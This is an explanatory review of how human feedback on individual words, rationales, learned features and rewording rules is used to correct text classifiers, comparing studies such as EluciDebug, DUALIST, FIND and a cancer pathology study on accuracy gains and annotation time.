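# Correcting text classifiers by marking which words matter

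## What it means to correct a classifier by marking words

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into a fixed set of classes. Spam filters are a familiar example, and other classifiers file email into folders, separate favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, or pick out abusive comments for a moderator. Developers train classifiers on examples rather than writing the sorting rules by hand. A developer collects texts, labels each one with the right class, and runs a training procedure that adjusts the numbers inside the program (its parameters) until its predictions fit the labels as closely as possible. The program can then sort new texts.

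A text classifier learns to rely on any word that helps predict the labels in its training data, including words unrelated to the subject. One remedy is to show a person the words that drove a prediction and ask which of them should count. The person's answer is a form of word feedback, which is any human input about how much individual words in a text should count towards its label. Developers can use this feedback to change the classifier.

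### Shortcuts, and the tests that miss them

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It correctly labelled 94.0% of the posts held back from training. But its predictions were based partly on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The word is a shortcut, a cue that goes with a label in the training data but is not a reason for it.

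The ordinary test could not expose this, because the held-back posts had the same quirks as the training posts. So Ribeiro and colleagues also ran an out-of-domain test, which uses texts from a different source, on 819 web pages for each of the two subjects. Accuracy fell to 57.3%, when guessing would give about 50%. A second version, trained after the researchers had removed many of the misleading words by hand, scored lower on the newsgroup posts (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%), so anyone choosing by the ordinary test would have picked the one that did worse on the web pages.

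Accuracy also misleads when one class is rare. If 5% of comments are abusive, a program that never flags anything is 95% accurate. Many studies therefore report F1, which combines two other measures. Precision is the share of flagged texts that deserved the flag, and recall is the share of deserving texts that the program flagged. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

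A program with a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.5 has an F1 of about 0.62. A program that flags nothing has a recall of zero, so its F1 is also zero.

A classifier may not rely on every shortcut available in its training data. In MNLI, a large set of sentence pairs labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, the odds of the label "contradiction" are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" is present. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) point out in *UNMASK* that this figure alone doesn't show whether a model trained on those pairs relies on the word. To test whether a classifier relies on a cue, they have a language model rewrite a text to remove the cue but keep the meaning, then see whether the classifier's probability for the label associated with it drops. Nine of ten candidate cues passed this test for BERT and six for RoBERTa, two widely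 used models trained on the same data. Correcting a classifier therefore requires information about that classifier as well as its data.

### What an explanation shows

That information usually comes from an attribution, a set of scores estimating how much each word contributed to a prediction. Most programs split text into tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes one importance score per token as the most common form of explanation by highlighting. Some methods delete or mask tokens and measure how the output changes. Others calculate how sensitive the output is to small changes in the numbers that represent each token.

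LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, makes many copies of a text with random words missing, runs the classifier on every copy, and fits a weighted sum to the results, with copies closest to the original counting most. The weights in that sum are the word scores. The screen shows the few words with the largest scores, often coloured by the class each one makes more likely.

These scores are estimates, and they can be wrong about the model while looking sensible to a reader. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue for separating plausibility, which is whether an explanation agrees with the reasons people would give, from faithfulness, which is whether it reflects what the model actually used. They imagine a display that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would get better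 at deciding when to trust the classifier, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how it works.

The distinction matters for word feedback because someone looking at a highlighted word can judge whether it should matter to the label, but cannot see whether it mattered to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore rule out human judgement as a test of faithfulness. If the attribution is unfaithful, people may strike out words the model barely used and never see the shortcut it relied on. A faithful but implausible explanation is often what a debugger hopes to find, as with "Posting", which was useful because it looked absurd.

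Faithfulness comes in degrees, and Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to measure it that way. In one early check, Ribeiro and colleagues built classifiers that used at most ten words per text, so they knew which words LIME should identify. LIME recovered more than 90% of them. This result is encouraging, but these classifiers are far simpler than the ones that most need explaining.

### One round of correction

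*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) describes EluciDebug, a program that looks like an ordinary email client and sorts messages about hockey from messages about baseball. It began with five labelled messages of each kind and 1,185 still to sort. For each word on its list, the program estimates how much more likely the word is in one class than in the other. It then multiplies these ratios, adjusts for the sizes of the two folders, and picks the more likely class.

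With so few examples, coincidences in the data can mislead the program. Suppose Bob wrote most of the hockey messages in the training set. The program has estimated that the name "Bob" is four times as likely in a hockey message as in a baseball message, and that "pitcher" is twice as likely in a baseball message as in a hockey message. Bob then writes a message about a baseball pitcher. If the folders are the same size and the other words favor neither sport, the odds are 4 to 2 for hockey, a probability of about 67%, and the program puts the message in the wrong folder.

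The explanation on the screen shows both words, each in the colour of its sport, with "Bob" in larger type. The user sees that "Bob" caused the mistake and removes it from the list of words the program may use. With only "pitcher" left to count, the odds become 2 to 1 for baseball, the message changes folders, and "Bob" disappears from the explanation. The program also recalculates its predictions for every other message containing "Bob". EluciDebug immediately puts a grey background behind messages whose predicted topic has changed and uses arrows to show where the program's confidence rose or fell. The user can reverse the step with an undo button.

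The user could have dragged the message to the baseball folder instead. This is label feedback, which confirms or corrects the class of a whole text. It would have given the program one more baseball message containing both "Bob" and "pitcher", without indicating which word was the reason for the label. Kulesza and colleagues make this argument with the example of an engineer, Alice, who files a colleague's hockey email under sports and can only hope that the system learns from the topic and not the sender. Alice also keeps a folder named after that colleague for his messages on any other subject, and for that folder his name is the right cue. A word's relevance therefore depends on the label, and an instruction to ignore the word everywhere can make the classifier worse.

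Explaining, collecting feedback and updating the model are the three steps of the general scheme that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021), in *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, drew from earlier studies. Developers can run the cycle once or repeat it, so that people deal with the worst faults first and the finer ones later. The last step can take any of three routes:

- Change the model's parameters directly, for instance by raising or lowering the weight of a word.
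- Change the training data, for instance by deleting a word from every training text, and train again.
- Change the training procedure, for instance by adding a penalty when the model's attributions stray from what people marked.

### Marks, scores and rationales

Research papers use "human explanations" or "feedback" for several different tasks. The narrowest is the word mark, a yes-or-no judgement of whether a word shown in an explanation is relevant to the label. Ribeiro and colleagues had crowd workers do this by choosing which displayed words to delete. A mark can apply to one text or to the whole model. In *XMD* (2022), a tool for debugging language models, users can click a word in the explanation of a single text, or in a model-wide list that ranks words by their average importance across all the texts containing them. Researchers still use this format. In *Human-in-the-Loop User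 Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) had participants adjust a list of the words most relevant to a text's topic, partly because this task, unlike drawing a box around an object in a photograph, has no single correct answer.

A word score requires more from the person, who gives a number or slider position for how much a word should count. In EluciDebug, each word has a bar for each sport, and dragging a bar up makes the word stronger evidence for that sport. The 40 people who used this version made an average of 18.3 such adjustments, removed 8.2 words and added 34.5 words of their own. The program started with a list of only ten words, which probably explains much of the adding. Still, a form that allowed only verdicts on displayed words would have kept these users from giving most of their feedback.

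A rationale is the set of words a person highlights as the reason for a label, and collecting one doesn't require a model. In *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) asked annotators to highlight the words and phrases in a film review that indicate whether someone should see the film. They wanted to learn from fewer examples. A labelled review contains hundreds of words that might account for the label, and the highlights reduce the number of candidates. One of the researchers annotated 1,800 reviews, highlighting an average of 8.55 passages in each.

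Unmarked words in a rationale are hard to interpret. Under the film-review guidelines, annotators did not have to mark everything and could skim plot summaries, so an unmarked word may be irrelevant, redundant or overlooked. An annotator who highlights "pitcher" has made no definite judgement about "Bob", unlike one who strikes "Bob" from a displayed list. Training methods often ignore this difference. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025), for example, codes every highlighted token as 1 and every other token as 0, then trains the model to match that pattern, which teaches it to disregard every word the annotator left unmarked.

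Much of the evidence about word feedback comes from rationales, which researchers can collect once, publish and reuse with any later model. By contrast, people mark an explanation in response to one model's behaviour. *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations* (Hartmann and Sonntag, 2022) reviews methods for learning from highlights. It covers more studies of rationales than studies in which people corrected a displayed explanation, a set-up it treats separately as debugging. Kamp and colleagues used six datasets, none of which involved people responding to a classifier. In four of the six, the "rationales" are annotations that other researchers had made for another purpose, such as tagging names. A gain from training on rationales is therefore only indirect evidence about marks. It shows that a model can benefit from information about which words matter, but not whether people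 reacting to highlighted words on a screen will supply that information equally well.

### How typical word marks are

The claim that word marks are the usual form of correction comes from a survey by Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni. They selected 15 studies, all on English data, that used explanations to expose faults in language-processing models and human feedback to fix them. Thirteen were about classifying single texts. The counts below come from the survey's table of these studies. Four studies collected two forms of feedback, so each of them appears in two rows.

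| Form of feedback | What the person does | Studies (of 13) |
|---|---|---|
| Word marks | Judges displayed words relevant or irrelevant | 6 |
| Word scores | Adjusts how much a word counts | 2 |
| Label feedback | Confirms or corrects the class of a text | 6 |
| Learned features | Judges patterns detected by units inside a neural network | 1 |
| Rules | Judges rewording rules that expose the model's errors | 1 |
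| Reasons | Writes out how words combine to justify a label | 1 |

Seven of the 13 text classification studies in Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's table collected word marks or word scores, and one of those collected both. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni write that "most" of the studies asked for word marks, but this is true only if word scores are included, and then by a margin of one study. Label feedback was as common as word marks. In one of the seven studies, the researchers used a program instead of people to simulate the answers, and it treated 20% of the input words as relevant.

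Bhavya Ghai and colleagues, cited in the survey, suggest that the field settled on text classification because lay people can read a list of keywords and say which belong, whereas correcting a system that parses or translates sentences takes linguistic knowledge, and experts are costly to recruit. The survey adds two exceptions within text classification, identifying a text's author and spotting fake reviews. People are generally bad at both, so their opinions of the keywords are little help.

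All seven studies also used older kinds of classifier, which treat a text as a collection of words. Five used the same family of method as EluciDebug, and none used a neural network. In these older classifiers, a word on the screen corresponds to something in the model, and deleting it has a predictable effect. A neural network has no single entry for "Bob" that a user could delete.

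## When to ask for word marks and when for more labels

Most people who can judge highlighted words can also label texts, so a developer with a few hours of someone's time has to decide which to ask for. The decision depends on how long each answer takes and how much it improves the classifier. Studies often count the answers but ignore the time they take, which is misleading when one kind takes five times as long as the other.

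### The EluciDebug experiment

Kulesza and colleagues tested EluciDebug on 77 people, none of whom had more programming experience than an introductory course. Each person had 30 minutes to get the program to sort hockey and baseball messages as accurately as possible. Forty people used the full program, which let them edit words and label messages. The other 37 used a version without explanations, which only let them label messages.

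| Average per person | Words and labels | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 47 | 182 |
| Words added | 34.5 | none |
| Words removed | 8.2 | none |
| Word scores adjusted | 18.3 | none |
| All actions | 108 | 182 |
| F1 gain per action | 0.34% | 0.16% |
| Final F1 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Final F1, retrained on labels with all words as inputs | 0.87 | 0.94 |

Each action by the group with word tools improved the classifier about twice as much as an action by the label-only group. But the group with word tools made a change every 17 seconds on average, compared with every 10 seconds for the label-only group. Multiplying the number of actions by the gain per action gives a total rise in F1 of about 0.37 with word tools and 0.29 with labels only. Measured by time, the advantage of word tools was therefore about a quarter.

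Even that smaller advantage depends on the decision to have the program use only ten words unless the user edited the list. Kulesza and colleagues wanted users to see every word the program used without being overwhelmed by a long list, and offline tests had found no benefit in going from 10 words to 50. People in the label-only group couldn't edit the list. After each new label, the program picked the ten most informative words again and ignored everything else in the messages. If a message contained none of the ten, the program could classify it only by the sizes of the two folders.

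After the sessions, Kulesza and colleagues retrained each person's classifier on the messages that person had labelled, this time using all the words in them. The ranking reversed: the label-only group scored 0.94 and the group with word tools scored 0.87. The label-only group's 182 labelled messages held evidence about many words, which the ten-word limit had kept the program from using. The other group had only 47 labelled messages. The retraining used labels alone and ignored that group's word edits, so the second comparison is between many labels and few, and doesn't test word feedback.

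The first comparison isn't a fair test either, because it compared word edits with labels that the program could barely use. The group with word tools scored 0.85 with its edits and a short word list. Making every word available raised the score to 0.87, even with the edits (about 60 per person) discarded. Kulesza and colleagues did not test a classifier with the full vocabulary, the labels and the word edits together, which is the combination a developer would want.

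The word tools may also have discouraged people from labelling. Three people who had the tools labelled nothing, while everyone in the label-only group labelled at least 56 messages, more than the average for the group with the tools. But the labels that group did give seem to have been well chosen. For the same number of actions, the label-only group never had the better classifier, even after the retraining, when word edits had no effect.

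F1 also doesn't measure what people learned about the program. On a test of how it made its predictions, people who had seen explanations scored 15.8 out of 24, and the others scored 10.4. Most of the difference came from words with no obvious connection to the topic, which are the ones someone debugging the program needs to notice. People with the word tools rated the program as more helpful (4.8 against 4.3 on a six-point scale), and the researchers found no evidence that using the tools felt like more work.

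### The cancer pathology study

A much larger comparison favours labels. Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability of Clinical Text Classification Models?*, trained neural networks to identify from pathology reports which of 69 body sites a cancer had started in. All the models in the main comparison learned from the same 87,252 labelled reports. Some also received 96,679 rationales from specialists, while others received 96,679 more labelled reports instead.

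The researchers used two models. The first was Clinical Longformer, a network for long documents that other researchers had pretrained on medical text. The second added a component that weighs the importance of phrases. Besides accuracy, they report macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the individual sites, so that a rare cancer counts as much as a common one.

| Model | Measure | Original reports | Plus rationales | Plus more reports |
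|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical Longformer | Accuracy | 0.885 | 0.888 | 0.903 |
| Clinical Longformer | Macro F1 | 0.567 | 0.571 | 0.611 |
| With phrase component | Accuracy | 0.900 | 0.904 | 0.908 |
| With phrase component | Macro F1 | 0.597 | 0.617 | 0.625 |

Adding more reports improved the classifier more than adding rationales in every comparison, and Metzner and colleagues advise anyone who mainly wants accuracy to label more documents. Rationales produced about 9% of the macro F1 gain that extra reports did in the plain model, but about 70% in the model with the phrase component. When the researchers left out the rationales that gave the least support to a prediction on their own, the model with the phrase component reached a macro F1 of 0.620, and its margin of error overlapped with that of the model trained on more reports.

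The advice also assumes that a rationale and a labelled report take equal effort. A rationale averaged 14 words, about 4% of the report it came from. A report averaged nearly 600 words, and labelling one means reading enough of it to choose among 69 sites. Metzner and colleagues give no times for either task, but their results imply break-even points. If gains grow roughly in proportion to the number of items, rationales would give the model with the phrase component more macro F1 per hour as long as each took less than about 70% of the time needed to label a report. For the plain model, each rationale would have to take less than about 9% of that time, which would be hard to achieve.

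Highlighting these rationales may have taken the specialists only seconds per report. Registry software had coded the reports automatically, and specialists reviewed about a tenth of those it had coded with enough confidence. They highlighted a passage only when they disagreed with the software's diagnosis, and by then they had already read the report and found the right answer.

This procedure also biased the sample, as Metzner and colleagues acknowledge. All the original training reports were cases in which a specialist had overruled the software, while most of the test reports were a random sample from the registries. The additional reports seem to have been a random sample too, except that the researchers matched the mix of cancer sites. If so, they added the ordinary cases that were missing from the training data but made up most of the test set, whereas the rationales could only add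 detail about the overruled cases.

The format of the rationales may also have limited the gains, but it doesn't alone explain why they were small. The researchers added each rationale as a separate short text with its own label, so nothing in the training connected the highlighted words to their place in the full report. Two methods that do make this connection did worse in preliminary experiments. One trained the model to predict which words the specialists had highlighted, and the other directed its attention to them.

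Redundancy in the reports may explain more. When Metzner and colleagues deleted the highlighted words from the training reports, the plain model's accuracy fell only from 0.885 to 0.881, and the other model's stayed at 0.900. The remaining 96% of the text contained enough evidence to learn most diagnoses. But when Zaidan and colleagues deleted the highlighted phrases from their training set of film reviews, the classifier became significantly worse. A developer could run the same check on a few hundred rationales before paying for thousands.

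However, a model that does well without the stated reasons might be using either other good evidence or shortcuts. Only an out-of-domain test could distinguish the two, but the pathology models were tested on reports from the same three registries that supplied their training data.

Metzner and colleagues also tried adding 100, 500 or 1,000 rationales for each of ten common cancer sites. The results were erratic. For kidney cancer, the plain model's F1 rose from 0.521 with no rationales to 0.554 with 500, then fell to 0.432 with 1,000. These models still had all 87,252 labelled reports, so the experiment doesn't show what rationales do for someone starting with a handful of labels.

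### How long each answer takes

Raghavan, Madani and Jones (2006), in *Active Learning with Feedback on Both Features and Instances*, timed eight people, most of them graduate students. Participants saw one word at a time and said whether it would help distinguish the two classes. Later they labelled whole documents. Judging a word took 2.8 seconds on average, and labelling a document took 14.3 seconds. The researchers expected people to judge words faster in a list, where neighbouring words provide some context.

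*Closing the Loop* (Settles, 2011) reports similar figures for DUALIST, a program that displays documents on one side of the screen and a column of suggested words for each class on the other. Clicking a suggested word took 3.2 seconds, typing a new one 5.9 and labelling a document 10.8. Skipping a document too ambiguous to label took 9.9 seconds, almost as long as labelling one.

Marking rationales takes far longer than labeling alone. Zaidan and colleagues timed four people on film reviews, and the averages below are calculated from their figures for minutes per kilobyte of text.

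| Task | Average time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Judge a word shown alone | 2.8 s | Raghavan and colleagues |
| Click a suggested word | 3.2 s | Settles |
| Type in a new word | 5.9 s | Settles |
| Label a document | 10.8 s | Settles |
| Label a document | 14.3 s | Raghavan and colleagues |
| Label a film review | 28 to 104 s | Zaidan and colleagues |
| Highlight a rationale in a labelled review | 59 to 154 s | Zaidan and colleagues |
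| Do both at once | 71 to 248 s | Zaidan and colleagues |

Marking a word takes between a fifth and a third as much effort as giving a label, while marking a rationale in a film review takes more. Evidence that one is worth collecting is therefore weak evidence that the other is.

Labelling and highlighting a review together saves time, because a person who labels it has to find reasons anyway. The two annotators who were paid students took no longer to do both than to highlight alone. Metzner and colleagues agree that collecting both at once gives the most benefit for the effort, though they advise against adding rationales to documents that already have labels.

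These studies are small, and annotators' speeds varied. Three of Zaidan's four annotators took roughly twice as long to label and highlight as to label alone, and the fourth took four and a half times as long, so the average may not match any of them.

Settles also measured what people could achieve in six minutes. Five members of the research group trained classifiers on university web pages, science newsgroup posts and film reviews. They tried each collection in three ways, labelling both words and documents, only the documents the classifier was least sure about, or only randomly chosen documents. DUALIST uses the full vocabulary alongside the word marks, the combination that the EluciDebug experiment did not include.

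Marking words as well as labelling documents gave a better classifier than labelling documents alone at most points in 13 of the 15 comparisons, and about as good a classifier in the other two. In one of those two, the participant typed in four words and ignored all the suggestions. In the other, 71% of the participant's word marks were for a single class, which biased the classifier towards it. This is good evidence that word marks help in the first few minutes, but six minutes is too short to show whether document labels alone would have caught up.

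### Turning seconds into a choice

To compare two kinds of feedback, a developer can calculate the gain per hour for each:

gain per hour = gain per item × 3,600 / seconds per item

In the experiments by Zaidan and colleagues, a classifier trained on 800 labelled film reviews was 86.9% accurate. Labelling another 800 raised accuracy to 88.5%, a gain of 0.0020 percentage points per label. Highlighting rationales in 400 of the original reviews raised it to 89.2%, a gain of about 0.0058 points per highlighted review, so highlighting a review looks nearly three times as effective as labelling a new one.

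The two paid students worked at very different speeds, and their times lead to opposite choices.

| | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
| Time to label a review | 62 s | 28 s |
| Time to highlight a rationale | 98 s | 132 s |
| Accuracy gain per hour of labelling | 0.12 points | 0.26 points |
| Accuracy gain per hour of highlighting | 0.21 points | 0.16 points |

Student A should highlight and Student B should label, because highlighting is worthwhile only when a rationale takes less than 2.9 times as long as a label. The other two annotators in the study had ratios of about 1.5 and 1.6, so they should highlight too. The gains are approximate for all four, because they come from rationales that one of the researchers wrote. Student B marked twice as many passages per review as Student A, and might have saved time by marking fewer. When Zaidan and colleagues randomly discarded some of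 the passages in every review, the results were much the same as when they kept all the passages in fewer reviews.

Whether to ask for word marks or more labels changes as the work goes on. Highlighting the other 400 original reviews would raise accuracy by only 0.1 points, to 89.3%, which isn't worth the time. Labelling 800 new reviews and highlighting half of them would raise it to 91.7%. The best plan in this case is to keep adding reviews and highlight some of them, preferably while labelling them.

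A developer starting a new project won't know the gains in advance but can estimate them with a pilot. Each person labels one batch of texts and marks words in another, and the developer times both tasks. The developer then trains on each batch separately and compares the improvements on the same test set. A small pilot gives noisy estimates, so it can settle the choice only when the difference is large.

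### Which conditions favour each

Word marks help most at the beginning, when few documents are labelled. Raghavan and colleagues used their participants' earlier answers to simulate a program that asks for one label and shows up to ten words in each round. With seven labelled documents, the marks raised F1 from 0.49 to 0.60 for telling baseball documents from hockey ones, and from 0.04 to 0.60 for finding news stories about Hurricane Mitch.

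Judging 50 words over five rounds takes about as long as labelling ten more documents, so the gains from marks should be compared with the gains from ten extra labels. Interpolating between the scores that Raghavan and colleagues report for 7 and 22 labels, we estimate that a classifier trained on 17 labels without marks would score about 0.58 on the sports messages and 0.07 on the hurricane stories. The marks therefore helped little more than the extra labels would have on the sports messages. They helped far more on the hurricane stories, where the topic was rare and one name nearly identified it.

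The supply of useful words also runs out. In the hurricane example, there was little to gain from asking about words after the tenth round. Settles's participants spent most of their first three minutes on words and then moved to documents without being told to. Marking more words can even make a classifier worse. In a simulation by Settles, this happened to a classifier of Reuters news stories when the number of marked words rose from 10 to 100 per class, because the extra words included weak clues such as "south" for company acquisitions.

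**Scarce texts.** Someone who sets up a new email folder has no messages to label yet, but can type in the words that belong there. If no more documents are available, Metzner and colleagues recommend adding rationales to all the existing ones, or at least considering it for the rare classes. They are less confident about adding rationales only for common classes.

When a classifier relies on a known shortcut, more labels from the same source may do nothing to remove it. In the newsgroup collection of Ribeiro and colleagues, labelling more posts would mostly have confirmed the link between "Posting" and atheism. An annotator can strike out the word in a few seconds. The alternative is to find texts that break the pattern, and only about one in a hundred posts containing the word did.

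As with the newsgroup posts, an ordinary test may show no gain from removing a shortcut. *ER-Test* (2022) compares neural networks trained on short film reviews with and without an explanation loss, a training penalty for the distance between the model's attributions and the words people marked. In one of the better versions, accuracy on reviews from the same source was 94.1% with the penalty and 94.2% without it. The penalty raised accuracy on other sources, from 90.7% to 92.0% on product reviews, from 92.1% to 94.6% on restaurant reviews, and from 89.8% to 95.5% on longer film reviews.

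Those figures are averages of three training runs, and the last baseline varied widely between runs. The choice of method also mattered, since one version of the penalty cut accuracy on the longer film reviews to 74.7%.

The marks in that experiment may not have needed an annotator. *ER-Test* also tried ready-made lists of positive and negative words in place of the rationales for individual reviews. With the same version of the penalty, the lists gave 92.0%, 94.1% and 95.8% on the three outside sources, about the same as the rationales. They did less well on tests of specific language skills, where only one version of the penalty reduced the average failure rate. For a common task such as sorting favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, a developer should try an existing list before paying anyone to highlight words.

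**Long documents.** Length should favour word marks over labels somewhat, because judging a list of words takes the same time however long the documents are. But Raghavan and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.29) between a document's length and the time people took to label it, perhaps because the topic of a news story is clear from its opening. Length matters more when the label depends on details that could be anywhere in the text. Rationales still require that reading, so it makes sense to ask for them while someone is reading the document to label it.

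More labels are the better choice when texts are plentiful and quick to read, the classifier can use the full vocabulary, and the texts it will sort come from the same source as the training texts. The hockey and baseball messages met all these conditions once Kulesza and colleagues lifted the ten-word limit. Half an hour of labelling by novices then produced an F1 of 0.94.

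## When to ask about learned features, rules or reasons instead

People mark words one at a time, so their marks can't describe a fault in how a classifier handles words together. For example, "not bad" is praise in a film review, but marking "not" or "bad" separately can't show that. A developer can instead ask people whether a pattern inside the network is useful, whether a rewording should leave the label unchanged, or why a text deserves its label. The answers can convey more, but they usually take longer to give, and some of the questions suit only particular models.

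### What a word mark cannot express

Many simple classifiers give each word a weight and add the weights up. Suppose such a classifier calls a review favourable when the total is above zero. Let b be a constant that it adds to every total, and let g, h and n be the weights of "good", "bad" and "not". To get four very short reviews right, the weights must meet four conditions:

- "good" is favourable: b + g > 0
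- "not good" is unfavourable: b + g + n < 0
- "bad" is unfavourable: b + h < 0
- "not bad" is favourable: b + h + n > 0

The weight for "not", n, must be negative to turn the total for "good" from positive to negative, but it must be positive to turn the total for "bad" from negative to positive. No number is both, so the classifier will get at least one of the four reviews ("good", "not good", "bad" and "not bad") wrong, whether its weights come from training or from a person moving sliders. Deleting "not" doesn't help, because "good" and "not good" then become the same text.

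A developer can handle negation by giving the phrase "not good" its own weight. A neural network can also learn the effect of "not" from enough labelled examples. But marking "not" as relevant doesn't specify that effect, because the mark is correct in both "not good" and "not bad", where the word changes the label in opposite directions. Marking the whole phrase provides more information, but training methods that code every marked token as 1 discard the connection between the words.

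Hancock, Bringmann and colleagues (2018), in *Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations*, point out that highlighting also struggles to express the absence of a word, or a requirement that at least two words be present. Their annotators often gave reasons of this kind. One annotator, deciding whether a sentence described two people as married, answered no because "married", "spouse", "husband" and "wife" did not occur in it, which left nothing to highlight. Other reasons relied on order, such as "risk of" coming before the name of a disease, or on the number of words between two names.

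### Switching off learned features

A neural network turns a text into a list of numbers before it chooses a class. Each number measures a learned feature, and a final layer weighs the features as evidence for each class. *FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) let people switch individual features off. It used small convolutional networks with 30 features each, in which each feature responds to runs of two, three or four words.

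The person sees one word cloud per feature. It contains the runs of words from the training texts that activated the feature, with the strongest in the largest type. One cloud included "love love", "love my" and "loves his". The person says which class the cloud fits, or that it could be either. Ten crowd workers answered each question, and a feature stayed on only if the majority chose the class that the network was using it to support. The corrected network calculates

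class probabilities = softmax((W ⊙ Q)f + b)

where f is the list of features, W holds their weights, b holds one constant per class, and softmax turns the totals into probabilities. Q is a grid of ones that multiplies W entry by entry. Switching off a feature changes its column in Q to zeros. The developer then retrains the final layer on the original data and leaves the rest of the network alone.

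Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues trained networks on the newsgroup posts about Christianity and atheism and tested them on the web pages from the LIME study. They switched off about 14 of the 30 features based on the workers' answers. Macro F1 fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on the newsgroup posts but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on the web pages. Removing words by hand produced the same pattern in the LIME study, but that study used a different classifier and measure, so the two results don't show which kind of feedback works better.

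An experiment with clothing reviews gives a clearer example of a pattern that word marks would miss. One feature responded to "my … year old", as in "my 3 year old son loves this", which was common in favourable reviews. None of these words looks suspicious in a list, but the word cloud shows the whole pattern. The workers switched off six features in all, which improved the average score on reviews of music, restaurants and mixed products. The gain was smaller than on the web pages because most of the features were already relevant.

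Features can also be too coarse to correct. In networks that separated surgeons' biographies from nurses', the workers' answers reduced the difference in error rates between men and women, from 0.250 to 0.163 on one measure based on false positives. But in networks that detected abusive comments, the answers made gender bias worse. Many features responded to phrases such as "these girls are terrible", and the workers kept these features because the phrases were abusive, even though they also mentioned a gender. A single annotator then switched off every feature involving gender words, 18 of the 30 on average. This reduced most of the bias measures but lowered macro F1 on the original data by 4%. Marking words would have been more precise here, because a person can strike out "girls" and keep "terrible".

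FIND handled gender bias in abuse detection well only under the single annotator's stricter policy, though Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni later cited this bias as an obvious fault that the method handles well.

Judging a word cloud takes no technical skill, but larger networks have more clouds to judge. BERT-base, the smaller standard version of BERT, has 768 features before its final layer. Checking them all with ten workers per cloud would take 7,680 answers, compared with 300 for the small networks. The clouds also worked less well for recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, perhaps because the clouds didn't accurately show what each feature detected. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suggest combining FIND with training methods that keep different patterns in separate features, which would also help with phrases that mix gender and abuse.

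### Accepting or rejecting replacement rules

Some classifiers give different answers to sentences that mean the same thing. *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) describes a program that searches for these cases. It paraphrases sentences using translation models, keeps the paraphrases that change the prediction, and generalises them into replacement rules. In a classifier of film reviews, replacing "movie" with "film" reversed 2% of previously correct predictions, and replacing "is" with "was" reversed 4%.

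People accept a rule if the replacement preserves the meaning. The developer applies the accepted rules to the training texts and retrains the classifier on both the originals and the rewritten copies, so it learns to give both the same label.

Twenty-six people with graduate training in machine learning or language processing first tried to write such rules, then judged 20 that the program had found. For film reviews, writing rules took them 12.9 minutes, and their rules reversed 3.3% of correct predictions. Judging the program's rules took 5.4 minutes, about 16 seconds per rule, and the ones they accepted reversed 10.9%. People are evidently better at recognising a rewording that keeps the meaning than at guessing which one will change a classifier's prediction.

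Ribeiro and colleagues then retrained the classifier using the 16 rules that at least 20 people had accepted. Its error rate on sentences rewritten by those rules fell from 12.6% to 3.4%, with no significant change on ordinary sentences. But the same rules produced both the rewritten training sentences and the test sentences, so the result doesn't show whether the classifier became more robust to other rewordings.

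Word marks could have solved part of this problem, since a person could mark both "movie" and "film" as irrelevant. Rules are more useful when both versions of a text contain words that should count, or when a whole phrase changes, as when "the movie is" becomes "it is". Rules are less likely to expose a shortcut such as "Posting", because a paraphrasing program has no obvious synonym to try. The rewriting test by Ravuru and Srivastava applies a similar idea to shortcuts.

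### Writing structured reasons

Yao, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Refining Language Models with Compositional Explanations*, asked people to describe the pattern behind a model's mistake, using sentences that a program could read. The annotator sees a text with its words coloured by attribution score, labels the text, and looks for words with the wrong scores. For "They prove more distressing than attractive", which the model classified as positive, an annotator wrote that X is "distressing", Y is "than" and Z is "attractive", that X is negative and Z is positive, and that X, Y and Z appear in that order with nothing between them. The annotator then advised raising the score of X.

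A parser turns this description into a rule and searches unlabelled texts for matches. The search can allow synonyms, so the rule above also matched "Self-flagellation is more depressing than entertaining". Each match receives the annotator's label and advice. The researchers then retrain the model on the labels, with an explanation loss that moves its scores in the direction the annotator advised.

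The advice can also cover pairs of words. For two words p and q, the model has an interaction score:

interaction(p, q) = score of p − score of p when q is masked

If a classifier treats "good" as positive evidence on its own but as negative evidence after "not", the interaction between the two words is strongly negative. An annotator can ask for that interaction to be stronger or weaker without changing how the classifier treats "good" elsewhere.

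Yao and colleagues adapted models trained on one source of text to a new source. They compared reasons with the labels that annotators could have given in the same time, between 204 and 464 labels. The table shows BERT-Large's F1 on the new source. The two hate-speech models were trained on different datasets, HatEval and Stormfront, and both classified posts from the social network Gab.

| Training on the new source | Hate speech, from HatEval | Hate speech, from Stormfront | Sentiment, from music to film reviews |
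|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.314 | 0.419 | 0.877 |
| Labels, best method | 0.433 | 0.488 | 0.894 |
| Advice on scores only | 0.375 | 0.457 | 0.894 |
| Advice and matched labels | 0.461 | 0.522 | 0.903 |
| All available labels | 0.525 | 0.538 | 0.944 |

Reasons worked better than labels in all three columns, although the difference in the first was not statistically significant. But advice about scores, used alone, was no better than labels, and it was worse on hate speech. Much of the benefit therefore came from using the rules to label more texts, which ordinary word marking doesn't do.

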